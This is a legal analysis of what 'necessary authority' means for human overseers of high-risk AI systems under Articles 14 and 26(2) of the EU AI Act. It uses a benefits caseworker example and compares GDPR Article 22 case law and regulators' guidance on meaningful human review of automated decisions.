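# Overseers' authority and freedom to depart from AI outputs under the EU AI Act

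## What does the AI Act require of the people who oversee a high-risk system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages and will apply in full only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026. The Act bans a small number of practices, imposes transparency duties on some others, and reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights when used in areas such as hiring, lending, policing or the award of benefits. One of these requirements is human oversight, which means that people must be able to follow what a high-risk system is doing while it is in use, and to intervene.

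Most of the law on this is in Articles 14 and 26. They place duties on the organisation that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it, but none on the overseer, the natural person to whom an organisation assigns the oversight. These organisations must equip the overseer for the job, including with "authority", which the Act does not define.

### Which systems are high-risk

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

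Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU product safety law requires a third-party assessment of that product. Otherwise the classification depends on what the system is for. Article 6(2) refers to a list of uses in Annex III, which the software consultancy INNOQ summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. Lawyers tend to call the systems on this list "stand-alone", because they are not parts of a regulated product.

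Point 5(a) of the high-risk list in Annex III, as worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that analyses whether an applicant qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission treats this system as high-risk even though a human takes the decision. In several of the neighbouring examples, its reason is that the output "materially influences" what the human then does.

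Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category, including those that perform narrow procedural tasks. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can qualify, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim cannot. A system that profiles people can never qualify, and a provider who relies on the exemption must document the assessment beforehand, according to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission presents the draft guidelines on its AI Act information platform, as datalawgy noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) dates the draft to 19 May 2026 and reports that it is not binding and that adoption of the final version is planned for the end of 2026.

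### What the provider must build and what the deployer must arrange

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a benefits system is a provider, and the agency that buys and uses it is a deployer. An agency that builds a system for itself and runs it under its own name has the duties of both.

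Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, who must design the system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. How much oversight is needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might put a warning on the screen and leave it to the deployer to have a second official read every refusal.

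Article 14(4), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, then lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily;
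- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a given case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Point (d) matters most for authority because it is the only one about the outcome of an individual case. Points (a) to (c) cover what the overseer knows and notices, and (e) covers the running of the system as a whole. Because (d) applies "in any particular situation", the overseer does not have to show that the system is broken in general before setting one output aside.

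The Act does not define the four options in point (d), but on their ordinary meaning they apply at different stages of a case. Not using the system means deciding a claim without looking at any output, for example because the claim is too unusual for the system. Disregarding an output means reading the recommendation and giving it no weight. Overriding means entering a different result in place of the recommended one. Reversing means undoing a result that has already taken effect, for example by restarting a payment that the system has stopped. "Departure" is a convenient word for all four.

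Software that only let the official confirm its output would hardly satisfy point (d), at least in a setting like benefits, where a wrong output can make someone lose their income. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room for argument when less is at stake. The duty, however, applies to the system as the provider hands it over. A provider can supply an override button and explain its purpose in the instructions, but it has no control over whether the agency's procedures allow a junior official to press it, or over what happens to the official afterwards.

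Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(1) also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions when using the system. Under Article 26(3), they remain free to organise their own resources and activities when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice. The Act therefore prescribes no rank, job title or reporting line for an overseer. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, overseers need competence, training and authority "to properly fulfil" their tasks, but the recital leaves the meaning of "authority" open.

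Article 14(5) uses nearly the same wording for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act sets no minimum number of overseers for any other high-risk system.

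### A caseworker with an override button

A caseworker in a public employment agency might use a system like the one in the Commission's example. For each application, the screen shows a recommendation to grant or refuse the benefit, with a period and an amount, and buttons to accept or override it. Under the agency's written procedure, the caseworker makes the decision. The system recommends refusing one claim, apparently because of a gap in the applicant's work record. But the file contains a letter from a former employer that explains the gap, and the caseworker thinks the claim is valid.

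The software gives the caseworker what Article 14(4)(d) calls for. But the caseworker also has a daily target for completed cases and a manager who looks at the team's figures. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, while overriding it means filling in a form, spending some minutes that count against the target, and possibly talking to the manager. If the claim later turns out to be bad, the form has the caseworker's name on it.

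None of this is improper in itself. An agency that spends public money has good reason to want prompt decisions and a record of why its officials depart from a recommendation. Some departures will also be mistakes. Only warranted departures, which correct an output that was wrong or unfit for the case, are worth protecting.

The caseworker clearly has formal authority, because both the procedure and the software include a right to depart from the AI output. It is less clear that the caseworker has practical freedom, which means being able to use that right when a case warrants it without facing personal consequences that would deter a reasonable person. Those consequences may be extra time or paperwork, as here, but they may also be lost standing or pay, discipline or blame. If the "necessary authority" in Article 26(2) means only formal authority, the agency met that requirement when it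 adopted its procedure. If it also includes practical freedom, whether the agency has met it depends on how the target, the form and the manager affect the caseworker's ability to depart in day-to-day work.

### When the duties apply

No deployer has to comply with Article 26(2) yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. According to the recitals, the EU delayed the rules because technical standards were not ready and Member States were late in setting up their authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*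 (2026) that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own later decision that standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

The wording of Articles 14 and 26 is the same as in 2024. The amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change in Article 14. The amendments did soften the related duty on AI literacy. Under the new Article 4, organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that the more specific requirements of Article 26(2) still bind deployers of high-risk systems. The amendments also add Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

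For products, the amendment changes where the articles apply more than what they require. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so a deployer could still have to give its staff the necessary authority even where the provider's design duties have been reduced. Machinery, however, has moved to the part of Annex I to which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 14 to the separate law on machinery by August 2028, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. On the present text, an employer that runs an AI-controlled machine covered by that law would therefore have no duty under Article 26(2) for that machine.

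Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 applies this exemption by type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, later copies of the same design are exempt too. A bank could keep using an old credit-scoring system for years after December 2027 without Article 26(2) applying to it, as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

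Public authorities have that option only until 2 August 2030, by which date providers and deployers of systems intended for their use must comply in any event. If the caseworker's agency puts its system into service before 2 December 2027 and the design does not change, the agency may have until 2 August 2030 to meet Article 26(2). A significant redesign after December 2027 would bring the duty forward. An agency that starts using an entirely new type of system in 2028 would have to assign suitable overseers from the first day of use.

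## What does "necessary authority" mean in Article 26(2)?

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on the meaning of EU law, has not yet interpreted "authority" in Article 26(2). It usually considers the ordinary meaning of a provision's words, their context and the rule's purpose, and sometimes the drafting history. If the provision still allows more than one reading, the Court prefers the one that gives the rule practical effect.

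"Necessary authority" can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading requires only formal authority, such as a written power to override the system. The broad reading also requires that overseers be free in practice to use that power. An inspector could confirm formal authority by reading a job description and examining the software, but to confirm practical freedom, the inspector would also have to find out what happens to overseers who override the system.

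### The word in English, German and French

In English, "authority" can mean a right to decide, as when an official has authority to approve payments. It can also mean the standing that makes other people accept a decision. A junior doctor may have the right to halt an operation but lack the standing to make the surgeon stop. The French text uses "autorité", which has both meanings.

The German text uses "Befugnis", the ordinary word for a legal power or permission, such as a police officer's power to search a house. It does not normally describe personal standing, so it points towards the narrow reading. But all the official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and where they differ the Court interprets the rule by its purpose and general scheme. The German word also doesn't settle how much power is "necessary" under Article 26(2), since a power can exist in law and still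 be too weak for its purpose.

### How the word got into the Act

The Commission first used the word "authority" in its April 2021 proposal, but only in a recital. The oversight measures identified by the provider were to guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers had the competence, training and authority "to carry out that role". The phrase remains in Recital 73 of the final Act. The proposal's articles placed no matching duty on deployers, then called "users". Users had to follow the provider's instructions but kept their discretion over how to organise the work.

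The Council, which represents the Member States, turned the phrase into a duty. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) lists four sets of amendments from 2022 that touched on human oversight, two from the French presidency of the Council and two from the Czech. By the end of that year, the Council's text required users to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The present Article 26(2) differs only in saying "deployers" instead of "users" and in adding closing words on support.

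In June 2023, Parliament proposed instead that Article 14(1) require overseers to have "the necessary support and authority to exercise that function". It also wanted the two people who check biometric identifications under Article 14(5) to have competence, training and authority. Its version of the deployer's duty did not mention authority. It required overseers to be competent, qualified and trained, and to have the resources needed for "effective supervision" of the system.

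The final Article 26(2) is the Council's sentence with "as well as the necessary support" added, probably as a concession to Parliament. None of the three institutions' texts defined authority. Parliament put authority next to support and tied both to the overseer's function, which suggests that stating the authority in a job description is not enough. But the negotiators dropped Parliament's wording on resources and effective supervision, and a deployer could argue that they deliberately chose the less demanding duty. I am wary of either inference, because a compromise text seldom reveals why negotiators chose one phrase over another.

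The policy papers that preceded the proposal are no clearer. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI gave several examples of human oversight, including validating an output before it takes effect, revising it afterwards, and stepping in while the system is running. They report that a 2021 Commission plan added that the final decision in policing, migration and asylum should always rest with a human. All of this assumes someone who can change the outcome, but does not address how that person's employer might react.

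### The case for a written power

The structure of Article 26(2) favours the narrow reading. Deployers must assign oversight to people who "have" competence, training and authority, so deployers need to check for these before the assignment. They can check a written mandate just as they can check a training certificate. Support is listed separately, at the end of the sentence. If time, staffing and management backing count as support, authority does not have to cover them, and reading it to include them would leave "support" with little to add.

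The neighbouring provisions are also consistent with this reading. Article 14(4)(d) requires the provider to enable overseers "to decide" not to follow an output, and a deployer that permits them to use this function arguably gives them the necessary authority. The two people who check a biometric match under Article 14(5) might have that authority simply because the deployer has appointed them to do the check.

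Legal certainty is probably the best argument on this side. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine, so deployers need to know in advance what it requires. Nearly every workplace has targets and managers, and the Act does not specify how much pressure from them is too much. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a lack of concrete standards leaves organisations, especially small businesses without a compliance department, unsure whether they comply. A written power at least gives deployers something definite to put in place.

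EU legislators have been more explicit elsewhere. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers work organised through apps, requires similar authority for overseers and, unlike the AI Act, separately protects them from adverse treatment.

Finally, the expert group that advised the Commission before it proposed the Act regarded oversight as one safeguard among several. Griesel and Matschak read the group's report as allowing intensive testing to make up for weaker oversight. On that view, the law need not require perfect conditions for every overseer.

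### The case for a power that works in practice

The broad reading starts from the word "necessary". Authority must be necessary for some purpose, which recital 73 describes as carrying out the oversight role and recital 91 as properly fulfilling the overseer's tasks. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but the Court uses them to interpret articles. The oversight role is meant to prevent harm, and an overseer who notices a wrongful refusal but lets it stand for fear of a reprimand has not prevented any, even if the procedure allowed them to overturn it.

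Article 14(2) weakens the argument about testing, because it aims oversight in particular at the risks that remain despite the provider's other safeguards. Good testing can reduce the number of errors that reach the overseer, but it cannot correct the ones that do.

Article 14(1) also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard. They discuss the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, and reject the view that a provider meets it merely by supplying a warning. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight loses its meaning if nobody asks whether the warning works. The same reasoning applies well to authority, because a right to override does not make oversight effective if nobody dares to use it.

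Article 14(1) addresses the design of the system, which is the provider's job. Laux and Ruschemeier deal with this difficulty by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They consider it plausible that deployers must make overseers aware of automation bias to the extent that deployers control its causes, which include workload and the working environment. Deployers have at least as much control over how difficult or risky it is for overseers to depart from an output, because they set the targets, design the forms and decide whom to discipline.

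The words "to decide, in any particular situation" support the same reading. Someone who expects a penalty for one of two answers can still choose, but the choice no longer depends only on the case. Article 14(5) supports this reading even more clearly. It requires two separate checks on a biometric match because the second person might catch the first one's mistake. If the second person is a subordinate who would suffer for disagreeing, the deployer may have only one real check, even though two people signed.

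Defenders of the broad reading also distinguish authority from "support". Support is help the overseer receives, such as time, advice or technical assistance, while authority concerns what others in the organisation must accept from the overseer. The two overlap, but the Act also lists competence and training separately, even though they overlap too.

However, the broad reading cannot mean that overriding must take no effort or that nobody may question an override afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that overseers can also reject outputs too readily, which harms the deployer and sometimes the rights of the person concerned. An agency must be able to correct an official who overrides carelessly. The broad reading rules out burdens that would deter a reasonable person from making a warranted departure.

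On balance, the broad reading is stronger. It fits the purpose of oversight and the word "necessary", and it would not let a deployer comply by granting a power on paper while punishing its use. The concern about legal certainty is serious, but it is mostly about where to draw the line, and the Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 26 could help with that. Even if the Court limited "authority" to a written power, the deployer would still have to provide "necessary support". A manager who penalises justified overrides is hardly providing it, so a purely formal right to override could still breach Article 26(2).

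### Can a deployer require approval for overrides?

The main objection to the broad reading is that, under Article 26(3), the duty to assign suitable overseers is "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom of organisation. Targets, reporting lines and approval rules all seem to fall within that freedom, so a deployer could argue that Article 26(2) does not restrict them, however much they discourage overrides.

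But the stated purpose of the freedom in Article 26(3) is to implement the oversight measures indicated by the provider, and an arrangement that stops such a measure from working does not implement it. The drafting history supports this. The clause was already in the Commission's proposal, under which users had only to follow instructions. When the Council added the duty to assign suitable people, it extended the clause to cover that duty. The Council is unlikely to have meant to create a duty in one paragraph and, in the next, let users avoid it by the way they organise their work. The more natural reading is that deployers must give overseers the necessary authority but may choose how.

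The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions. If they require that the person reviewing an output be able to override it without prior approval, the deployer cannot add an approval step. If they do not address this, the deployer has more freedom to add one. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's other legal obligations, so a national rule requiring two signatures for certain public payments would still apply.

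Suppose an agency lets caseworkers accept an AI system's recommendation on their own but requires a manager's approval to override it. Whether this is lawful depends first on whom the agency has named as overseer. If it has named only the caseworker, the rule looks unlawful even on the narrow reading, because the caseworker has no power to decide against the system. The agency could assign oversight to both the caseworker and the manager. Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 14(4) applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so some members of a team may not need every power.

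The manager would then have to meet the conditions of Article 26(2) as well, which means understanding the system and having enough time to look at the file. The manager would see only the cases that caseworkers bring forward, so if caseworkers are reluctant to bring them, nobody with the power to override looks at the rest. On the broad reading, the agency would therefore have to make sure that caseworkers can ask for approval without suffering for it, and that the manager does not routinely refuse.

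Under the two-person check in Article 14(5), either person can stop the deployer from acting on the system's identification by withholding confirmation. By contrast, the agency's rule lets one person follow the system but requires two to depart from it.

Some overseers may only be able to escalate, meaning that they can report a doubtful output to someone else but cannot change it. They can contribute to oversight, but they cannot be the only overseers of a system that recommends refusing people's benefits, because somebody must be able to take the decision described in Article 14(4)(d). Escalation may also come too late to prevent harm if the refusal goes out to the applicant while the case is waiting. An overseer has modest power over the outcome if reporting a case puts the refusal on hold until a person has decided.

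Escalation is easier to justify for stopping a whole system. Halting it may affect thousands of cases, and Article 26(5) makes the deployer itself responsible for suspending a system when there is reason to think it presents a risk. An organisation could sensibly reserve the decision to halt for senior staff, provided they can act quickly, and still let a caseworker override the result in a single claim.

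### What scholars have written about authority

Legal scholars have written a good deal about human oversight but much less about the word "authority". Laux and Ruschemeier quote Article 26(2) in full but then ask only what kind of "competence, training, and support" it requires, leaving out authority. Their argument about effectiveness is a strong basis for the broad reading, but they do not apply it to authority. They also note that complying with Article 26(2) does not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law, which has its own test.

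Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, lists authority among the requirements of Article 26. She warns that the demands on the quality of overseers may exist "only on paper", because the Act does not expressly require deployers to verify that overseers have the competence they need. This criticism, too, is mainly about competence. Levitina does suggest that deployers could introduce safeguards against retaliation, so that fear for their jobs does not deter workers from challenging a system. She presents this as a possible addition to good governance, not as something that Article 26(2) already requires.

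A 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues lists sufficient causal power over the system and its effects as one of the conditions for effective oversight. This condition concerns what the overseer can bring about, and it does not come from the word "authority" in the Act. It can support either reading, depending on whether fear of a penalty limits a person's power or only their willingness to use it. Langer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, describe it as treating oversight design as a matter of technology, individuals and environment, including job design and working conditions. That wider view fits the broad reading better.

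Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing compliance. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button or whether the overseer has been trained. An empirical test would measure whether overseers notice bad outputs and correctly override them. The researchers warn that checklists can certify compliance without showing that oversight works, while empirical tests are expensive and hard to transfer from one setting to another. None of their sample checklist items concerns authority. A checklist would be enough to verify authority on the narrow reading, but the broad reading calls for at least some evidence of what happens in practice.

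Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, raises a more fundamental doubt about whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. His 2022 paper, as quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), argues that oversight policies assume they can without examining the assumption, and that such policies can let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm. The quoted passages do not discuss authority, but they count against the narrow reading, because a written power is the kind of reassurance Green distrusts. They also limit what the broad reading can achieve, since an overseer who is entirely free to depart from an output may still fail to see when to do so.

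### The caseworker under each reading

On the narrow reading, the employment agency in the earlier example has given its caseworker the necessary authority. The daily target, the form and the manager's interest in the figures could at most raise a question about whether the caseworker has the necessary support.

On the broad reading, these facts don't settle the question. A short form asking for the reason would probably be acceptable, as would a conversation with the manager about an unusual case. The answer would be different if the agency counted overrides against caseworkers in their appraisals without asking whether the overrides were right, or if the target left no time to read a letter like the one explaining the gap in this applicant's work record. A reasonable caseworker might then accept a recommendation that the file shows to be wrong.

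The agency could keep its targets and still comply. It could allow extra time for cases that end in an override, and have the manager review a sample of accepted recommendations alongside the overridden ones, so that caseworkers cannot count on avoiding scrutiny by agreeing with the system. Article 26(3) leaves the agency free to choose these or other arrangements, as long as the caseworker can grant the claim when the evidence supports it.

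## How do other laws test whether a human reviewer has real authority?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, courts and regulators have for years faced a question much like the one in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by a computer alone. An organisation can avoid the restriction by giving a human a part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out whether that part is real or a formality.

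### Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application, an example from the GDPR's recitals, as a similarly significant effect.

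There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

The rule dates from a 1995 directive. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, describe the older version as rarely enforced and easy to circumvent. For example, a company can get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every result and then claiming that a human decided.

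Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018. The key passage, which appears in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person responsible must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, but not if a person reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

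The guidelines do not bind courts and, like the AI Act, do not define "authority". In their example, the routine reviewer may well have the power to change results, but the decision still counts as automated because that power has no effect on the outcome. Under Article 22, then, a formal right to depart from the output is necessary but not sufficient.

### SCHUFA: how much does the output decide?

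SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Article 22 can therefore apply even if a human takes the final decision, a point also made in the papers of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament.

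The bank's staff presumably had the formal power to lend despite a poor score. The Court considered only how far the score determined the outcome, not whether staff had this power or felt free to use it. An organisation therefore gains little from a right to override that nobody uses. This is a rather blunt test of authority, because staff who follow an accurate score in nearly every case may be entirely free to ignore it. The Court also did not explain how much reliance is "strong".

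### Uber and Ola: what could the reviewers do?

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes one case in which four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems had flagged suspected fraud. They argued that no human had played a meaningful part in the deactivations.

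For three of the four drivers, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. In related data-access cases, the court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose personal data and explain certain automated systems.

The court thus treated authority as a fact for the company to prove. It also considered authority together with information, which makes sense because a reviewer who knows only what the system has flagged has little basis for disagreeing with it. The ruling gives less guidance on what would count as proof. Records of flagged accounts that reviewers had decided to keep open would be much better evidence of real authority than a job description.

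### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

The Austrian litigation involved a system much like the one in the caseworker example. The public employment service (AMS) planned to use an algorithm to sort job-seekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work: high, medium and low. A person's group would influence what support they received, but the adviser could change the group.

The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban later that year, reasoning that the final decision lay with the adviser. In December 2023, two weeks after the *SCHUFA* ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The lower court had to establish how far the advisers' decisions depended on the algorithm's result, because their right to make the final decision did not by itself decide the case.

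The Dutch data protection authority's consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), cites the case for a further rule, that an organisation must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt results uncritically. This rule concerns preparation more than authority, but an adviser who has never learned when a classification is likely to be wrong will seldom have a reason to change one.

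### Later cases

Two later cases have drawn a lot of attention but add little on the question of authority. In C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed transparency. Rijo reports that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets.

The other case is a fine of €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. It objected mainly that no human had taken part in the decisions, so it did not have to decide how much authority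 a reviewer must have.

Uber maintains that a human is always involved in permanent deactivations and that drivers can contest them (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026). If Uber shows on appeal that people were involved, the court may have to ask what those people were able to change. A right to contest the decision later is unlikely to be enough. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, who stressed that a human should have looked at the decisions first. A driver may go weeks without income before winning a challenge to the deactivation.

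### What regulators look for

Regulators have been more specific than the courts about what can prevent reviewers from using their authority. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) distinguishes the power to change an outcome from the independence to use that power. A prison officer, for instance, lacks the power to alter a prediction about whether an inmate will reoffend, or a judge's parole decision based on it. Reviewers who have the power may still lack independence, so the AEPD recommends checking for pressure from inside or outside the organisation, limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and any harm to reviewers who dispute one. It also asks whether reviewers have enough time. For example, someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour day would have to read about 21 pages a minute.

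The "Authority" section of the Dutch authority's March 2025 consultation paper says that reviewers need the formal power to overrule an output and must use it when necessary, but "may encounter obstacles in practice". In one example, a monitoring system alerts a manager to an underperforming employee. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the system. Other obstacles are a strongly hierarchical culture and harsh punishment for mistakes.

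The paper is not quite consistent on punishment. It recommends that organisations not punish reviewers for making a mistake, but adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for them. The most sensible way to reconcile these is probably to distinguish honest errors from careless work, but the paper does not make this distinction. It suggests questions an organisation can ask itself, including how often reviewers go against the algorithm, how easy it is to do so and whether they suffer for it.

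The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), organisations should give reviewers "genuine authority to override decisions" and monitor measures such as the override rate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance as practical help, not binding rules.

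Even so, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens relied on the guidance a few weeks later when supervising the Dutch tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention. The tax administration had reported human intervention for over three quarters of them. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to a letter of 8 August 2025, the authority told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. Staff must be able to go against the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders them, the decision may count as solely automated.

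The letter is the most direct official support for the idea that working conditions can make a formal power ineffective. An organisation could give every employee the right to override and still fall under Article 22 because employees have no time to use it. The letter is a regulator's view and not a court judgment, but it concerns actual tools in a large public body.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later relaxed this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most significant automated decisions if the organisation offers safeguards such as human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards"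 (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

The new law also puts the test in statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March 2026, is draft guidance on the new provisions. The final version had apparently not been published by mid-November, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

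The British position on authority is close to the 2018 European guidelines. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a summary for employers, explains that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the ICO, the British regulator, refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" among organisations. Whether a reviewer has real authority now matters less in Britain than in the EU, because a British organisation whose human review turns out to be a formality can usually continue its automated decision-making as long as it provides the required safeguards.

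### The Italian rule

Italian administrative law has its own rule, which grew out of disputes over teaching posts. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home against their stated preferences and that nobody could explain why.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted in judgment no. 8472 of December 2019 that public bodies may use algorithms, but it set conditions. One, derived partly from Article 22 of the GDPR, is that the decision must not be left to the algorithm alone. There must be a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code, Legislative Decree 36/2023, repeats this condition almost word for word for public bodies that automate parts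 of their procurement.

The word "refuting" matters most for authority, because an official who could only confirm the algorithm's ranking of bidders, or send it back for recalculation, would hardly satisfy the rule. The Italian rule resembles the AI Act more than Article 22 does, because it makes the human contribution a condition of using the algorithm, whereas Article 22 makes it a way to escape a restriction. But neither the judgment nor the code addresses what happens to an official who refutes a result, so the rule does not settle whether a formal power is enough.

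### What carries over to Article 26(2)

The 2018 GDPR guidelines and Article 26(2) of the AI Act both require competence and authority, and the two laws will often apply to the same person. When the employment agency's caseworker reviews a recommendation to refuse a benefit, the agency must comply with both laws. It would be strange if the caseworker needed real influence under the GDPR but only a written power under the AI Act. The GDPR materials therefore give some support to the broad reading of "authority", and the Spanish and Dutch lists of obstacles would be a good starting point for applying it.

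The support is limited because the GDPR test only decides whether a restriction applies. If the reviewer has no real part in the decision, it is solely automated, but it may still be lawful under an exception. Article 26(2) of the AI Act imposes a separate duty, and neither consent nor a contract releases the deployer from it. If national law allowed the agency to refuse benefits entirely by computer, with suitable safeguards, Article 22 of the GDPR would not require the caseworker to be free to override the system before a refusal goes out. Article 26(2) would still require the agency to give its overseer the necessary authority.

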